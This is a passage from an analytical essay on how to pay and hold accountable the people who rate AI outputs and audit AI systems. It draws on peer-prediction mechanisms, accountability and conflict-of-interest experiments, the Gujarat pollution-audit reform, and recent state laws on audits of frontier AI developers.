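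Peer prediction is designed to remove this temptation. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed using each rater's verdict to forecast a colleague's. Before reading the answer, the rater in the example would have put the chance of a colleague liking it at 26%. Liking it herself raises this to 38%, and disliking it would have lowered it to 22%. The employer treats a report that she liked the answer as a 38% forecast and a report that she disliked it as a 22% forecast. It then pays her using a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected pay to the forecast she believes. She therefore expects to earn more by saying she liked the answer, even though she expects her colleague to disagree.

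With the scoring rule above and £1 at stake, a rater earns only about 3 pence more on average by answering honestly. The employer also has to know how raters' expectations change with what they see. And the rater must expect her colleagues to be honest, because if they call everything bad, she earns most by doing the same.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses some of these problems by having each rater judge several items. A rater's pay rises when she agrees with another rater about the same item, and falls according to how often the two would agree if they were judging different items. Two raters who call everything bad agree just as often about different items as about the same one, so they earn nothing.

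Labels can defeat this method too. Suppose half the answers are labeled as AI and half as human, and two raters mark down every AI answer without reading any of the answers. Their ratings always match on the same answer but match only half the time on two different answers. The method pays them for this difference as evidence that they noticed something about each answer, even though they noticed only the label. The employer can hide the labels, or calculate agreement separately within each label so that following the label earns nothing. But raters could still coordinate on length or layout, which are harder to remove.

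In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analysed raters who can agree on something easier to observe than quality. They conclude that an employer who can verify some of the items may do better to pay raters based on those checks alone than to add peer prediction, which bases pay on how raters' reports compare with each other.

For example, specialists could establish the correct verdict for one item in twenty and mix these items in with the rest. If raters can't tell which ones they are, a £1 bonus for each checked item they get right gives them about as much reason to take care as a 5 pence bonus on every item. The checked items should include excellent answers from systems with a poor reputation and bad answers from systems with a good one, because otherwise a rater could earn most of the money by following reputations.

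### The experiment nobody seems to have run

To test whether paying for accuracy reduces category-based judgement of AI, researchers would have to randomise both the label and the pay. In a swapped-label experiment, they could pay a random half of the participants under each label for correct verdicts. If pay helps, the difference between the labels should be smaller among the participants paid for accuracy. No published experiment appears to have done this, either with a human label or with the names of different developers or countries, so the evidence on whether pay reduces this bias is indirect.

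Greiner and colleagues came closest to testing whether pay reduces a preference for people over machines. They varied pay and told some participants that the algorithm also incorporated human expertise. This description led participants to use its advice more, especially those on fixed pay. Participants who earned more for good estimates may have paid less attention to the description and more to the advice. But they were already relying more on the algorithm, so the description also had less room to increase their reliance. Both descriptions were of an AI, so the experiment did not test the preference for people over machines itself.

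Cost may be one reason the full experiment is missing. Testing whether a bonus halves a label's effect takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting the effect itself with the same reliability, because researchers must compare the label's effect with and without the bonus, and the difference is only half as large as the original effect. Antoniou's study, in which fewer than 300 people saw a label, was too small even to detect the label's effect reliably. An experiment with professional auditors would be harder still, since there are far fewer of them and their time costs more.

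Existing data could partly answer this sooner. Beck and colleagues assigned the bonus at random and have data on the attitudes to AI of about 1,230 workers, so they could check whether those attitudes predicted verdicts less strongly among workers offered the bonus. Their published analysis tests whether the bonus interacted with the other experimental conditions, but not whether it interacted with attitudes.

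## Do auditors judge more accurately when they are accountable and independently paid?

A program that ranks job applicants might place women below equally qualified men. Two auditors could both report to employers that the program passed, one because they wrongly decided that the gap reflects the applicants' experience, and the other because they recognised the fault but wanted to keep the developer's business.

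An auditor who misses a gap through poor judgment needs a better way of judging, such as a fixed test for that kind of gap or a colleague who questions her reasoning. An auditor who conceals faults needs to be paid by someone else, or to face a real risk that someone will discover what she left out. More training would help her understand those faults but wouldn't give her a reason to report them.

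### When having to give reasons helps

Holding people accountable for their judgements can reduce their biases, make no difference or make the biases worse, according to a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Accountability helps most when people don't know their audience's views, learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, and are asked how they reached their judgement, not only about its outcome.

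An auditor has more reason to test carefully if she knows from the start that she must explain her tests to people whose opinion she can't guess. If she knows that the regulator distrusts Chinese models, she can satisfy it by distrusting them too, which takes less work than testing one. If she learns only after writing her verdict that she must defend it at a hearing, she will probably look for arguments in its favour. And if the regulator will blame her for any later scandal but never ask about her methods, she is safest rejecting every system that might cause one.

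Without these conditions, people may conform. Hall (2015) cites a study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, so accountability can strengthen category-based judgement as well as weaken it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Almog's freelancers followed good AI advice less often when a specialist could see them doing it, and they may have been conforming in a similar way.

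A regulator can keep its own views quiet, but it can't hide the developer's. Every auditor knows that the developer would like to pass.

### Working for someone changes what people believe

The two failures are also harder to separate than the example suggests, because an auditor who wants to please a client may come to believe what the client says. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

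Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor judged five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, and those working for the investor in 21%.

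With five cases each, that comes to two extra approvals for every five auditors. The effect is modest, but its cause was also weak, since the client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just collapsed. The experiment can't show which group was right, since the auditors who imagined working for the investor may have been too strict.

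The researchers also varied the order of the questions. Some auditors worked out the correct accounting before saying whether they accepted the company's version, and others did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, so the experiment gave no evidence that the simple step of working out the accounting first helps auditors who tend to go along with their clients.

A second experiment distinguished what people reported from what they privately thought. It placed 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then privately gave the experimenter their own valuation. They earned a $3 bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had agreed on.

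Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages fell outside the range that earned the bonus. When asked how much their role had influenced them, the agents accounted for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million.

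Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client for future business. How agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even those on a fixed fee favoured their client's side. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan affected private beliefs more than money did.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the data. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment scheme, so it could have missed a moderate effect of money. Because every agent could earn the accuracy bonus, the experiment shows that the bonus did not remove the bias, but it can't show whether the bonus reduced it. The agents had also just advised their clients, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with that advice.

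A third experiment, also with 112 people, gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client favoured the client by about $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Limiting auditors' contact with the developer's staff may help, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

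This implies that a fixed fee is not enough for AI audits. It removes the reward for a favourable report, but the auditor may still feel that she works for the developer. Having an outside body choose the auditor could change that, but the body would then become the client. If its auditors know that it wants to catch developers out, they may lean towards finding fault.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

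The best evidence on independent pay comes from factory pollution audits. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and report the readings to the regulator.

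The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

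The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audits and randomly chose about half for a different arrangement, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
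- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air, including 73% with readings just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so the auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good.

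The new arrangement removed most of the false reporting. The figures below cover all pollutants and are approximate because they come from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New arrangement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the result, and neither can the extra income alone, since a firm could have spent it on careful work at every plant it audited. These auditors could evidently measure pollution when they had reason to, so their main failure under the old system was in reporting rather than judgement.

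Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its responses to plants that polluted at more than ten times a limit, but in under 10% of its responses to plants at less than one and a half times a limit. The plants most likely to face these penalties cut their pollution, while the others had little reason to. An accurate AI audit would likewise make systems safer only if a regulator or buyer acted on it.

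### Which part of the reform worked?

The plants received random assignment of auditors, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing more careful work. Backchecks alone leave plants free to hire auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

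The bonus for accuracy began a year later. When it started, the pollution auditors reported under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, interrupting a steady decline. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus made reports more accurate.

The researchers call this evidence non-experimental, and something other than the bonus may have caused some of the jump. They explained the bonus by applying its formula to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors got feedback on their accuracy at about the same time as they learned that accuracy would raise their pay. The researchers also reassigned auditors that year, and the mix of firms changed.

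As the researchers describe it, the bonus formula averages, across pollutants, the differences between an auditor's readings and the backchecks. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another equally too low could therefore look accurate. Anyone copying the formula could prevent this by scoring the size of each error separately.

There is also tentative evidence that the backchecks made reporting more accurate. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought someone might check there too.

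### When a second measurement doesn't settle the truth

An engineer with the same equipment can usually tell whether an auditor made up a pollution reading. Some AI audits can also be checked by repeating them. If a hiring program ranks a stored set of CVs, a second team can run the same version on the same CVs and compare the results. This works only if the developer keeps that version unchanged, because after an update, different results wouldn't show whether the first auditor had been dishonest.

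Other findings are harder to check. One auditor may conclude that a chatbot's safeguards against helping with weapons are adequate, and another may break them a week later with a cleverer request. The first auditor may have hidden the weakness, missed it through carelessness, or worked competently and still not found it.

This makes dishonesty safer. Let V be the value of the future business that an auditor keeps by filing a false report, p the chance that someone checks it, d the chance that the check proves it false, and L what she then loses. Leaving conscience aside, the false report pays if

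V > p × d × L.

Suppose an auditor can gain business worth $300,000 by lying, a regulator checks one report in five, and an auditor caught lying loses $2 million. If a check exposes 90% of false reports, she expects to lose $360,000 by lying and is better off being honest. If it exposes 30%, she expects to lose only $120,000, so lying is profitable. The regulator could check every report or raise the penalty, but a harsh penalty is hard to justify when the auditor may have made an honest mistake. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer reduces the business she can gain by lying, and this doesn't depend on how many false reports a check exposes. It is therefore more useful for AI audits than for pollution audits, although the developer could still offer a bribe.

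Random assignment can also reveal differences in auditors' standards when the correct verdict is unclear. If ten firms each audit 30 hiring programs picked at random, they should find faults at similar rates. A firm that fails 3 of its 30 when the others each fail 12 is almost certainly applying a different standard. The comparison can't show whose standard is right, and it misses any leniency that all ten share, but it can help the regulator decide which firms to investigate. Because it needs many audits, it works better for hiring software than for the most powerful models, which only a few companies build.

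A regulator could also create its own ground truth by planting faults for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor sometimes changes the thing being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. For an AI audit, engineers could, for example, alter a copy of the system so that it marks down applicants from one postcode. An auditor who misses the fault either didn't look hard enough or looked in the wrong place.

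Such a test measures skill and effort, but it measures honesty only if the auditor can't tell the altered copy from a real product that her client wants to sell. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, and an auditor who is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding the other.

### Who hires the auditor of an AI system?

Illinois has gone further than other US states in requiring audits of the companies that build the most powerful models, which the law calls large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, these developers must retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the comparable laws in California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside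 assessors. (New York City's Local Law 144 already required bias audits of some hiring software.)

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as examining the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for complying. This is narrower than examining whether a model is safe, since a developer might follow its published safety plan fully and still release a dangerous model because the plan was weak. But compliance is easier to check. Two auditors who read the same files should agree on whether a company carried out a risk assessment before release, because that is a matter of record.

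To protect auditors' independence, the Act bans any financial interest between auditor and developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes (Wilson Sonsini). It must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*) and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years after that (DLA Piper, 2026).

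These rules address part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found, because an auditor can't earn a bigger fee this year by approving the developer. But she can still hope that the developer will hire her again next year, and a reputation for leniency may bring her other clients. In Gujarat, the combination of outside assignment, a sufficient fee and repeated measurements changed auditors' reports. The Illinois protections listed above include none of these three measures.

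The Act comes closer to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Auditors know from the start that others may read their work, and the requirement to follow accepted auditing standards directs attention to their methods. But their closest audience is the developer, whose preferences they know.

California has taken a different route by regulating auditors. AB 1405, which concerns the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version covered audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to carry out, so it would have set rules for required audits without requiring any itself (California State Assembly, *AB 1405*). The March 2026 text included a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for handling reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405*.

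Gujarat's experience suggests that regulators should be cautious about relying on a register of approved auditors. The state's regulator certified auditors, made them rotate between plants and could remove them from the register, but it seldom had evidence that a particular report was false. A register is more useful when someone repeats part of the auditors' work, because the threat of removal is then credible.

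A discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", combines the two approaches. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and developers would hire them to carry out audits. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but developers could still choose the most agreeable of the licensed ones.

### The case for letting developers pay

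A developer that hires its own auditor can give her access quickly and under a contract that protects its secrets. She may need to see unreleased models, security arrangements and internal test results, and a company will probably show more to someone it trusts. A legal right of access, as in Illinois, weakens this argument for letting developers hire their own auditors, but a developer can technically comply and still be slow or unhelpful.

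Expertise is also scarce. An auditor needs time to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and a new auditor each year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial audits and suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complicated clients. A randomly assigned auditor might judge more independently than the developer's usual one but find fewer faults.

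Reputation can also encourage auditors to be honest. If buyers and insurers learn which auditors miss serious faults, a developer gains little from hiring a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat. But reputation was clearly not enough to keep audits honest there, and they point out that credit ratings in the United States went wrong even though a few well-known agencies dominated the market. They cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

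How much the conflict of interest matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer that wants to find dangerous faults before release has good reason to hire a strict auditor and listen to her, and a rule that delayed the audit by three months could do harm. If the same developer needs a certificate for a regulator or a customer, it has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. It makes sense to restrict developers' choice of auditor when they need a certificate, but not when they are looking for faults before release.

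A state could restrict developers' choice of auditor without making taxpayers bear the cost. It could charge each developer a fee high enough to pay for thorough work and assign a qualified firm for two or three years. The firm would still have time to learn the developer's systems, but it would not lose the next contract over a critical report. In Gujarat, the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Auditing a frontier developer would cost far more, and nobody can make a comparable estimate of the benefit, because it depends on how often an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have let a serious fault through.
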